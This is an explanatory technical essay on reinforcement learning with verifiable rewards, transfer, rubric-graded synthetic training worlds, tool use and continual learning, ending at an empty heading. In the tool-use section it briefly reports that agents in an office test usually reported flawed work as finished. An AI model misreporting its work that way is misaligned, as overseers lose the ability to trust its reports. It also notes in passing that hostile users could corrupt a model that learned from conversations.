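A cleaner test would keep the subject the same. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same total number of attempts in a simulated expense portal. One copy would attempt each claim 64 times, and the other would attempt 64 times as many claims once each. Both could train with PPO, which doesn't need a group of attempts at the same task. If the first copy improved much more, that would be good evidence that repetition itself matters.

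### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Raising the share of claims a model files correctly from 1% to 95% turns a useless model into a very useful one. RLVR can clearly produce this kind of improvement, but researchers disagree about whether it can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve at all before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't add to a model's reasoning capacity. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about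 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts.

To check whether the original model was just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new solutions.

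*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which RLVR on a single problem worked about as well as RLVR on 7,500. It also cites evidence that some models get better at maths even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. A single problem can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which answers models gave, but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

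*What Broke & Why* (2026) repeated the pass@k comparison on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, and called the result decisive. With one attempt per problem, RLVR raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while with 64 attempts the original model solved more problems. But the test had only 30 problems, so one problem would move the 64-attempt score by more than 3 points.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts, hides what models learn. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically zero. Further practice on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers the score on other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the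 twentieth pass over the problems raised one-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. On difficult tests, its score with 256 attempts per problem rose above the original model's. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, because GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group and all eight were wrong. Chen and colleagues' method gives each wrong answer a negative score without that comparison, so training can still steer the model away from its usual mistakes.

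They also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of the new successes may be luck. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has about a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so the original model could easily have been able to solve some of these problems before training.

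Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide better evidence that RLVR can add something. They trained a small model from scratch on puzzles in which fixed rules replace a group of letters with a single letter. Because they wrote all the training data, they knew what the model had seen. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". It had practised single steps like these, but no step in its training data went straight from "bae" to "a".

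The researchers then gave the model longer puzzles and limited each answer to 256 tokens, which was too short for the step-by-step solution. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After training with GRPO, it solved puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that combined several steps.

The model had never practised on the two hardest levels. It found shortcuts on easier puzzles, which it sometimes solved, and used them on harder ones. Practice can lead to success in this way even on a task where the model's initial success rate is zero. A second copy, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It copied both the useful and the invalid steps in those attempts, while GRPO discouraged steps that were more common in failures.

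Pre-training still mattered, because the model learned shortcuts reliably only if its pre-training data contained several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered through the data was not enough.

The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on puzzles about simplifying logic circuits. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved the longer puzzles in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per puzzle, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 puzzles at four increasing levels of difficulty.

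The token limit makes this look more dramatic than it is. With more tokens, the original models could probably have solved many of these puzzles one step at a time. Through GRPO, they learned a shorter method, which is a real skill but a smaller one than solving a new kind of problem.

The two sides are closer than they seem. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking, training can't make it produce anything that was impossible before. But a solution that doesn't turn up in 1,024 attempts is of no practical use, and if training makes it turn up within 16, it seems fair to call that a new ability. Yue and colleagues are probably right about short, ordinary RLVR on small models, and the small fall that Cai and colleagues measured with plain GRPO is consistent with this. Leading labs train much larger models for much longer, and no one has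 published the same comparison at that scale.

### Does practice carry over to other tasks?

Nobody can build an environment for every expense portal, so the value of practice depends on how far it transfers.

Practising skills separately often isn't enough to make a model good at combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained a small model with RL on pairs of maths skills, one skill at a time. The model often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but didn't reliably improve on problems that needed both. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) may explain why. RL on single operations improved accuracy on unfamiliar combinations by 10 points, while RL on problems that already combined several operations improved it by 37.8 points. Combined problems give a model practice at passing the result of one step to the next. A model learning to file expense claims may therefore do better by practising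 whole claims than by practising uploads and account codes separately.

The type of task matters too. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model practised writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate on unseen combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves, rose from almost zero to 60–70%. The researchers think unseen combinations were easier here than in mathematics because the model could join pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning. In both this study and *OMEGA*, success stayed near zero on problems that needed a fundamentally different idea. Both used 2025 methods on models that are weak by current standards, so this limit may no longer hold.

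Transfer between subjects is less predictable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites experiments in which RL on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked examples did. But it also cites evidence that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers. One company founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well as other kinds.

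Patel suspects that transfer from short tasks to long ones is also weak. Patel bases this on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Amodei was explaining a technical problem with long inputs, and Patel admits that this interpretation may read too much into the remark.

### Tasks without an answer key

Much office work has no single correct result that a program can check. For this work, a developer can write a list of things a good attempt should include, called a rubric, and have another model judge each attempt against it.

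Lyu and colleagues used this method in a world that was almost entirely written by models. A large model invented 15,096 tasks for imaginary people, such as an engineer with a faulty database, and designed a few software tools for each task. The tools weren't real, so when the agent used one, a second model made up the response. It kept a list of earlier responses so that the same request would get the same answer in every attempt. A model also played the user.

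The rubric for each task listed steps to complete, questions to ask the user and actions to avoid. An attempt's score was the average of the share of steps completed and the share of questions asked, or zero if the agent did anything forbidden. If an agent completed three of four steps in an expense claim and asked one of two necessary questions, it would score (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. It would score zero if it also submitted the claim without permission when the rubric forbade that.

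After training, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 42.9% on seven tests of tool use that it hadn't practised on, while a standard model four times its size averaged 36.0%. On customer service tasks for a telecoms company, the smaller model's score rose from 8.8% to 38.2%.

The user was essential to the training. The researchers had deliberately left important details out of the instructions, so the agent had to ask the user for them. When they put the details back in, the trained model scored only 28.9% on the telecoms tasks, hardly better than the 26.1% it scored without any invented tool-use tasks. An agent that files expense claims also needs to ask for missing details, because sometimes only the employee can explain a strange receipt.

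Writing the tasks took about 380 million tokens. At the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews, buying the same number of tasks from people would have cost between $3 million and $30 million, though those tasks would probably have been better. The approach may already be common. According to Lyu and colleagues, technical reports from developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, show that synthetic data is central to how they train agents.

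It's less clear that models can learn much this way without a stronger model as the teacher. The large model that wrote the tasks averaged 49.7% on the same tests, more than either of the two models trained on those tasks. Both did beat it on the telecoms tests, scoring 38.2% and 44.7% against its 37.7%.

The rubrics worked partly because they listed actions that a judge could look for in a log. A judge can easily see whether an agent checked the database before restoring it. The clarity of a chart is much harder to judge, and the model will learn whatever the judge happens to prefer, as happens when a model grades synthetic data.

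Yu and colleagues describe several methods that need no separate judge. The model answers a question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. This can make a model that is usually right more consistent, but it also reinforces any mistake the model usually makes.

In 2025, Redwood Research doubted that models would soon build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, and guessed that this might take about three years. It expected models to help people build mediocre ones much sooner. Coding ability has improved a lot since then, and a model that can see and use a real application may soon be able to make a good copy of it. Without that access, it would have to invent details such as the position of the upload button. Practice in an invented expense portal could still teach an agent to collect receipts, ask about odd ones and check the total.

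## What can external tools supply?

An agent that is bad at arithmetic can still check the total on an expense claim by running a calculator. With other tools it can look up an exchange rate or submit the form. Some of these tools replace skills that a developer could train into the weights with enough data. Others supply things that fixed weights can never contain, such as today's exchange rate.

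### How a tool call works

A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a request. Suppose its instructions describe an exchange-rate tool that needs two currencies and a date. To convert a hotel bill, the model writes a marker that opens a request, then the tool's name, the currencies and the date, then a closing marker. The harness then pauses the model, runs the exchange-rate program and adds the answer to the context window. The model resumes writing and can use the rate like any other text in the window, but its weights don't change.

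*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) distinguishes between models that can call a tool only once and models that can call one at any point. The second kind can use each result to decide what to request next. A tool can also have memory, so the same request may get a different answer later. For example, an expense portal's list of missing receipts gets shorter as the agent uploads them.

### From Toolformer to agents

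Early attempts to teach tool use often needed many human-made examples. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model with 6.7 billion parameters generate its own. They showed it a few examples of calls to each tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, then had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. Given the text "400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed the test", the model might insert a calculator call to divide 400 by 1,400 just before "29%".

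The researchers ran every call and kept the useful ones, using this rule:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's loss on the words after the call when given both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with the call alone and with no call. The researchers therefore kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict by at least a set amount, τ. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included.

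Toolformer's method collected examples slowly, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents. The model also couldn't pass one tool's result to another, because the researchers had generated each call separately, so its training data contained no examples of this.

Current agents routinely make long series of tool calls. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of work because a grader can score the final result without anyone labeling each call. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, from 2026, puts a few demonstrations in the prompt at the start of training and gradually removes them. Developers can also add a new tool without training the model. A 2025 tutorial, *Tool usage*, shows how to offer any Python function to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

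Access to a tool doesn't guarantee that a model can use it well. Hao, Jin and colleagues, in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling*, found that models often fail at multi-step tasks because they know too little about the tools. Specific examples reliably helped, while more abstract guidance did little. The translation experiments with Kalamang showed much the same.

### Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers

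Suppose a model has to multiply 483,920,175,634 by 907,264,518,392. With long multiplication, it multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which makes 144 products, and then adds up twelve rows. That takes roughly 280 steps. If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never checks its work, it will get the answer right about 76% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure drops to 6%.

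Longer numbers quickly make this worse, because the work grows with the square of the number of digits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that in a simplified kind of transformer, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of digits, which does not rule out shorter methods.

A model can calculate partial products correctly and still add them incorrectly. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) includes a very small model's attempt at 983 × 43. The model got all six partial products right, from 36,000 down to 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its training examples had required adding as many as nine numbers at once, with no running total. It got every multi-digit multiplication in the test wrong.

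Multiplying with no written steps is harder still, because each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits and on carries from other columns. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that ordinary training doesn't lead a transformer to learn these long-distance connections. A model did learn them when researchers trained it to work through the steps internally, so a transformer can do the calculation but has difficulty learning how.

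*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026) described multi-digit multiplication as unreliable "even for frontier models", but it cites work from 2019 and 2025. That work is weak evidence about the latest models, which can write out long calculations and check them.

With a tool that runs code, the model only has to write one line:

`print(483920175634 * 907264518392)`

Python returns the correct product, 439043605086753063260528, every time. The model still has to copy the two numbers into the code and the result out of it, but it no longer has to do the multiplication. Anyone who just wants the answer has little reason to train the model to multiply without a tool.

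### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much a model can store by training small models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. For comparison, recording which of 200 cities someone was born in takes about 7.6 bits (log₂ 200). *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data and a different method, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

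The largest rumoured model, with 10 trillion parameters, could hold 20 trillion bits, or 2,500 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. Google says its search index is well over 100 million gigabytes, at least 40,000 times as much. This ratio overstates how much more information the index holds, because web pages contain a lot of repetition and formatting, while the 2-bit figure is for distinct facts only.

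Wikidata, a free database of facts such as when a company was founded, makes for a fairer comparison. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) describes a searchable copy with 8.08 billion entries, built from a 39-gigabyte file. Storing that file's 312 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter would take 156 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Li and colleagues calculated that memorising 15 billion Wikidata entries would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. At that rate, OpenLink's copy would take about 540 billion parameters. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had half a billion parameters.

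On either estimate, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have plenty of room for Wikidata. Too little repetition is a bigger obstacle. Lu and colleagues' models could hardly memorise anything accurately in fewer than 35 passes, and most obscure facts don't come up that often in ordinary training text. Junk in the training data makes the problem worse. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge, even after 100 exposures to it. Marking the useful text with a special label cut that loss to a factor of two.

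Models also store facts inefficiently. Lu and colleagues found that a model used as much capacity to learn both who runs a company and which company that person runs as it did to learn two unrelated facts. A database can store that connection once and look it up from either the person or the company. It can also hold a company's private records, and an employee can correct an entry in seconds.

### Learning to look facts up

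*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs and experiments to compare memorising facts with looking them up. Here, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". A type of model can memorise such facts if, whatever the values are, some setting of its weights answers every question correctly.

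The limit on memorising comes from counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. Each possible set of facts needs a different setting, so there must be at least as many settings as sets of facts. If there are N people and attribute a has Vₐ possible values, it follows that:

P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ, summed over all attributes

In the experiments, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a date of birth (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Storing all four takes about 31 bits, or 7.8 bits per fact. Storing 10,000 facts would therefore take at least 9,800 parameters if each stored 8 bits, or 39,000 if each stored 2 bits, the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li. The number of parameters needed grows in proportion to the number of facts.

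Houliston and colleagues designed a transformer with at most eight layers that looks up facts about people in a database. It identifies which attribute is needed from the words around the person's name, writes the matching request, copies the name into it, and copies the database's reply into the answer. None of these steps depends on how many people are in the database, so the same small model works for a database of any size.

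The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates and stay below a maximum length, that the list of attributes is known in advance, and that the database returns the right value whenever the request is correct. It shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. The limit on memorising is a worst case because it assumes that any combination of values is possible. In experiments where relatives were more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to memorise the same number of facts.

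The experiments broadly matched the theory. Very small models that had to memorise facts needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact, or roughly 1 bit per parameter. With a database, the number of parameters they needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts tended to memorise the answers despite having the database, and did badly when given a new one. Models trained on more facts learned to write requests that worked on any database of the same kind. A model therefore needs enough training data to learn to use a tool, but it has to learn this only once.

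Houliston and colleagues also trained existing models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on as many as 50,000 invented facts. Memorising the facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at choosing a sensible ending for a passage of text. Learning to use the database took fewer than 20 training steps and hardly affected this ability. Some of this decline from memorising might have been avoided if the training had included ordinary text as well.

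Facts stored in a model's weights can be replaced. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) describes network layers built by hand to store facts, with a parameter count that grows no faster than the theoretical minimum. The researchers could then update a model by swapping in a layer with new facts. This was a small demonstration, and a database is still much easier to edit.

In a talk on the work, Odonnat (2026) advised, "Better to learn to use tools than to memorize facts." That makes sense for details such as this year's daily allowance for Lisbon. But an agent needs some general knowledge to search well, because it won't think to look up a daily allowance if it has never heard of one.

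### Testing the same model with and without a tool

Researchers can test whether a weakness comes from the model or from a missing tool by giving the model the same questions with and without the tool. If the model scores much higher with the tool, the lack of it was at least part of the problem. If the score hardly changes, the tool may be unsuitable or the model may be using it badly, and researchers can often tell which from a log of the tool calls.

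Schick and colleagues ran this test on Toolformer by blocking the marker that opens a call.

| Test | Original model | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9% | 5.9% | 27.3% |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% |

Training on examples of tool calls nearly doubled the arithmetic score even with the calculator off (middle column), so comparing Toolformer only with the original model would have overstated the calculator's contribution. Search added little on the quiz questions. Schick and colleagues noted that their simple search engine often returned poor matches and that the model couldn't rephrase a search.

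*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 575 requests written for particular online tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 67% of them with the tools and 10% without, and an open model, Qwen-72B, completed 54% and 9%. GPT-4o completed 68% with the tools. The paper gives its score without them as 29% in one table and 2.9% in another, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. The best models failed about a third of the requests even with every tool they needed, so more tools of the same kind would not have helped with those.

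More recent comparisons suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the task. Search helps a lot with the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified. In Artificial Analysis' office test, however, letting the best models edit files with code mainly made the work cheaper.

These tests show that a model can solve a problem with a tool, but not that it needed the tool. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models have stored most of the Wikipedia facts they fail to recall, so a correct answer after a search doesn't prove that the fact was missing from the weights. Web search can also exaggerate the gain if the model finds the test's answers online.

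### What the model still has to do

A tool doesn't help if the model fails to call it when needed. Although a search engine was available, Toolformer by default used a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in one quiz and scored 19.3%. The researchers then let it start a call whenever the marker that opens a call was among its ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely. With this change, it used a tool on every question and its score rose to 26.3%. But each call takes time and money and may return something irrelevant, so calling a tool every time also has drawbacks.

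The model also has to notice when a tool or a piece of information is missing. Treviño and colleagues tested this with FAIL-TaLMs, a benchmark of 1,749 examples and 906 tools. In 575 examples, the model had everything it needed. In another 599, the researchers removed a detail from the request, such as the city in a weather question, and in the remaining 575 they removed a necessary tool. They also asked each model whether it had the right tools for the task.

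When a tool was missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "no" or "I don't know" 70% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4o and 2% for the largest Llama model. Claude also correctly recognised that it had what it needed in 94% of the complete examples, so it wasn't doubtful about everything. But it often failed to act on its doubts. When the missing tool did something a person couldn't easily do instead, Claude expressed doubt in 85% of cases but declined only 9% of the tasks.

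When the models could ask a person for help, Claude's success rate on requests with a missing detail rose from 31% to 61%, but on tasks with a missing tool it stayed at 25%. A person can easily supply a detail, such as which city they meant, but can't replace a tool such as a rocket simulator.

GPT-4o may have had an advantage on the test because it also wrote the requests and graded the answers. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be much better at spotting a missing tool. But recent agents still often fail to notice their own mistakes. In Artificial Analysis' office test, for example, they usually reported flawed work as finished.

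Finally, the model has to judge whether a result is useful. One call generated for Toolformer, from a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", used the calculator to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, was correct but means nothing in that sentence. The rule for keeping calls gave this one a negative score, but an agent at work can't apply that rule because it doesn't have the text that should come next.

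The wrong tool can also return a believable answer. If a model did the twelve-digit multiplication in Excel, which keeps only 15 significant digits, it would get 439,043,605,086,753,000,000,000. The last nine digits are wrong, and the only sign of the error is that they are all zeros. Mistakes on an expense claim can be even harder to spot. If the agent asks for today's exchange rate when the policy requires the rate on the day of purchase, the tool will return a real rate and the calculator will multiply correctly, but the total will be wrong.

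## Does the lack of lasting memory hold models back?

Suppose an employee spots the wrong exchange rate on a claim in March and tells the agent to use the rate from the day of purchase. The agent can follow that rule for the rest of the session. In April it may make the same mistake, because the correction didn't change its weights. Engineers have several workarounds, and researchers disagree about whether these are enough.

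### Why a released model doesn't learn from its work

*Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains that praising a chatbot's answer does not change its weights, because they stay fixed after release. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, it is reading saved text from a separate database.

Developers have good reasons to freeze the weights. If a model learned from every conversation, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could damage what it had already learned. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that safety tests done before release may not be valid for a model that has changed since. Freezing the weights also saves money, because many customers can share one copy of a model. If each customer had a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 70B, every copy would take up 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per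 weight.

An agent's experience can still go to four places.

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The whole session, word for word | Everything, once the session ends | Memory and computing power for every token |
| Notes and summaries | Whatever the model chose to write down | Details that seemed unimportant, and skills that are hard to describe | Tokens to write the notes and reread them |
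| Retrieval from stored records | Every record, word for word | Any record the search fails to find | Storage, and a search for each task |
| Updated weights | Skills and patterns, in compressed form | Exact details, and possibly older skills | Training and testing, perhaps for each customer |

Most products already combine the first three. By early 2026, several companies offered context windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about the length of 25 novels.

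### What ten million tokens would take to store

A model stores lists of numbers called keys and values for each token in its context, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text whenever it writes a new word. This store is called the KV cache. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel uses Llama 3 70B to compare the size of the cache with the amount of information the weights store from training.

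The model has 80 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, each made up of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes per token

In training, 15 trillion tokens shaped 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

A byte is 8 bits, so the context uses about 35 million times as much storage per token.

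If a long office task uses half a million tokens, an agent uses ten million in 20 tasks. Keeping them all in Llama's context would take about 3.3 terabytes, which is 23 times the size of the model and would fill 41 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the same tokens were stored in the model's weights at the rate of its training data, they would take up 93 kilobytes, less than a third of what a single token needs in the cache.

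The comparison overstates the advantage of weights over context. The 0.075 bits is an average over a huge amount of repetitive text, and a model usually has to see a fact many times before it can recall it, so it would retain very little from one pass over ten million tokens of office work. The plain text of those tokens takes only about 40 megabytes, so an agent can keep it on a disk and load the parts it needs, which is how notes and retrieval work. Newer designs, several of which Patel mentions, also shrink the cache. The calculation is a good argument against keeping everything in context forever, but it doesn't show that the experience has to go into the weights.

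### Full history, notes or retrieval?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents get better at a job as they do more of it. In one of its six jobs, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, some of the tables and columns change, and the agent has to drop part of what it has learned.

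A strong model may do well without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that saves 40% of its queries without memory and 55% with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 25%. The best system averaged about the same gain across the six jobs.

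| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |
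| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This held for Claude, but not for GPT-5.4, where retrieval gained as much for the same price, or for Gemini, where the notepad did slightly better. Most of these figures have a margin of error of three to six points, and one has a margin of nine. The sequences were only tens of problems long, which probably favours the full history, since a year of work would not fit in the context window.

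Of the different memories, Claude's notepad was best at carrying lessons over when the job changed, while agents given their full history and the coding tool Claude Code adapted fastest to new information. Many agents formed a wrong belief early and stuck to it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An agent that writes such a belief into its notes could keep repeating the error for months.

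These are models from early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's notes may well work better. *MemoryBench* (2025) found that memory systems made poor use of user feedback, although a language model played the users. Neither result is much evidence about updating the weights, which Asawa and colleagues left out.

### Why new training damages old skills

Training a network on something new can ruin its performance on what it learned before. Researchers have known about this for over 35 years and call it catastrophic forgetting.

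The problem appears even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts an employee's daily travel allowance, where a is the basic rate for any trip and b is the extra for a trip abroad. At first a and b are both 50, so the model correctly predicts $50 for a trip at home and $100 for a trip abroad. Then the company cuts the home rate to $30, and a developer trains the model only on new claims for trips at home. Training lowers a to 30 and leaves b at 50. The model now predicts $80 for a trip abroad, although the correct allowance is still $100.

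The model could represent both facts, since a = 30 and b = 70 gets everything right. It would have reached those values if the developer had mixed in some old claims for trips abroad. Mixing in old material, which researchers call replay, also works in large models, but the more a model has learned, the more replay it needs.

Another method penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. A third, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing a few recipes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. The added weights can still worsen the model's other answers while they are in use, but a developer can remove them to restore the original model.

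Forgetting may be less of a problem for large models than this long history suggests. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers routinely train language models in several different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Wider networks and more pre-training both reduce forgetting, and the old knowledge is often still in the network and easy to recover. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Developers also train on large, carefully mixed datasets, whereas an agent at work would learn from a few narrow examples at a time.

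### Changing only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to put new facts into weights that the model hardly uses for its other knowledge. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model reads only a few slots, which it selects by matching the token against each slot's key.

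To teach the model a fact, they first ran several rewordings of it through the model and counted how often each slot was used. Some of those slots help with grammar or general knowledge, and changing them would do damage. So the researchers also counted how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text used each slot, and calculated a score:

score = (slot's share of all reads for the new fact) × log(1,001 / (web batches that used the slot + 1))

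Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the reads. If the first appears in all 1,000 web batches, the logarithm is zero and so is its score. If the second appears in only nine, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. The researchers changed the 500 slots with the highest scores and froze everything else.

The model was taught 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested on a separate set of factual questions. With the new method, its score on those questions fell by 11%. Teaching the same facts by changing all the weights of an ordinary model lowered the score by 89%, and using LoRA lowered it by 71%. The new method taught the trivia at least as well as the other two.

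This large difference held when Lin and colleagues used the same optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, for all three methods. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory slots to existing language models and also found little forgetting, whereas changing all the weights badly damaged their mathematical reasoning. But both studies taught the models facts, which a company can already keep in a database. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that the method will one day help agents get better at skills such as coding. Nobody has shown that a skill is stored in a few hundred slots, as a trivia answer seems to be.

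### Learning from a better-informed copy

On-policy self-distillation aims to teach a model skills. A model usually does a task better with helpful material in its context, and the method tries to train it to do equally well without that material.

Suppose the agent worked out in March that the employee number is on the Profile page. The developer uses two copies of the model. The teacher has the March session in its context, and the student has only the new task. The student attempts the task, and the developer then runs the teacher over the student's attempt. At each point, both copies give a probability for every possible next token. If the student has written "Open the", it might give "Settings" 60% and "Profile" 5%, while the teacher gives "Profile" 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference:

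loss = Σ D(P(next token | task, attempt so far), P(next token | task, March session, attempt so far))

The sum runs over every token in the attempt, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Where the copies already agree, D is zero and nothing changes.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. If the developer trained the student to reproduce the March session, it would also learn the typing errors and dead ends. Self-distillation doesn't need a grader, and it gives feedback on every token, whereas RLVR usually gives one score per attempt. But the student can only learn what the teacher learned from its context. The feedback also becomes less useful once the student has gone wrong, because the teacher is then evaluating steps it wouldn't have taken itself.

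The evidence on forgetting is conflicting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) gave the teacher expert demonstrations as extra material and reported that one model learned three skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. They used SDPO to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order, and repeated the sequence with GRPO.

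SDPO learned faster than GRPO. After the maths stage, the SDPO model scored 56.4% on a maths test, compared with 44.7% for the GRPO model and 32.7% before training. But after all four stages, the SDPO model's maths score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score had dropped to 9.9%, from 48.9% before training. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category.

That version of SDPO used a teacher whose weights never changed. In another version, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's after every step, and the model's scores fell to almost zero after the third stage. Wang and colleagues think the teacher picks up the student's flaws and then trains the student to repeat them. When they trained on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

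In the same study, SDPO did the most harm to tasks that were only moderately similar to the training material. Very similar tasks improved, and very different ones were mostly unharmed or got better. If office work follows the same pattern, training an agent on one expense portal might harm its ability to use another company's portal more than its knowledge of French.

### New domains and changing facts

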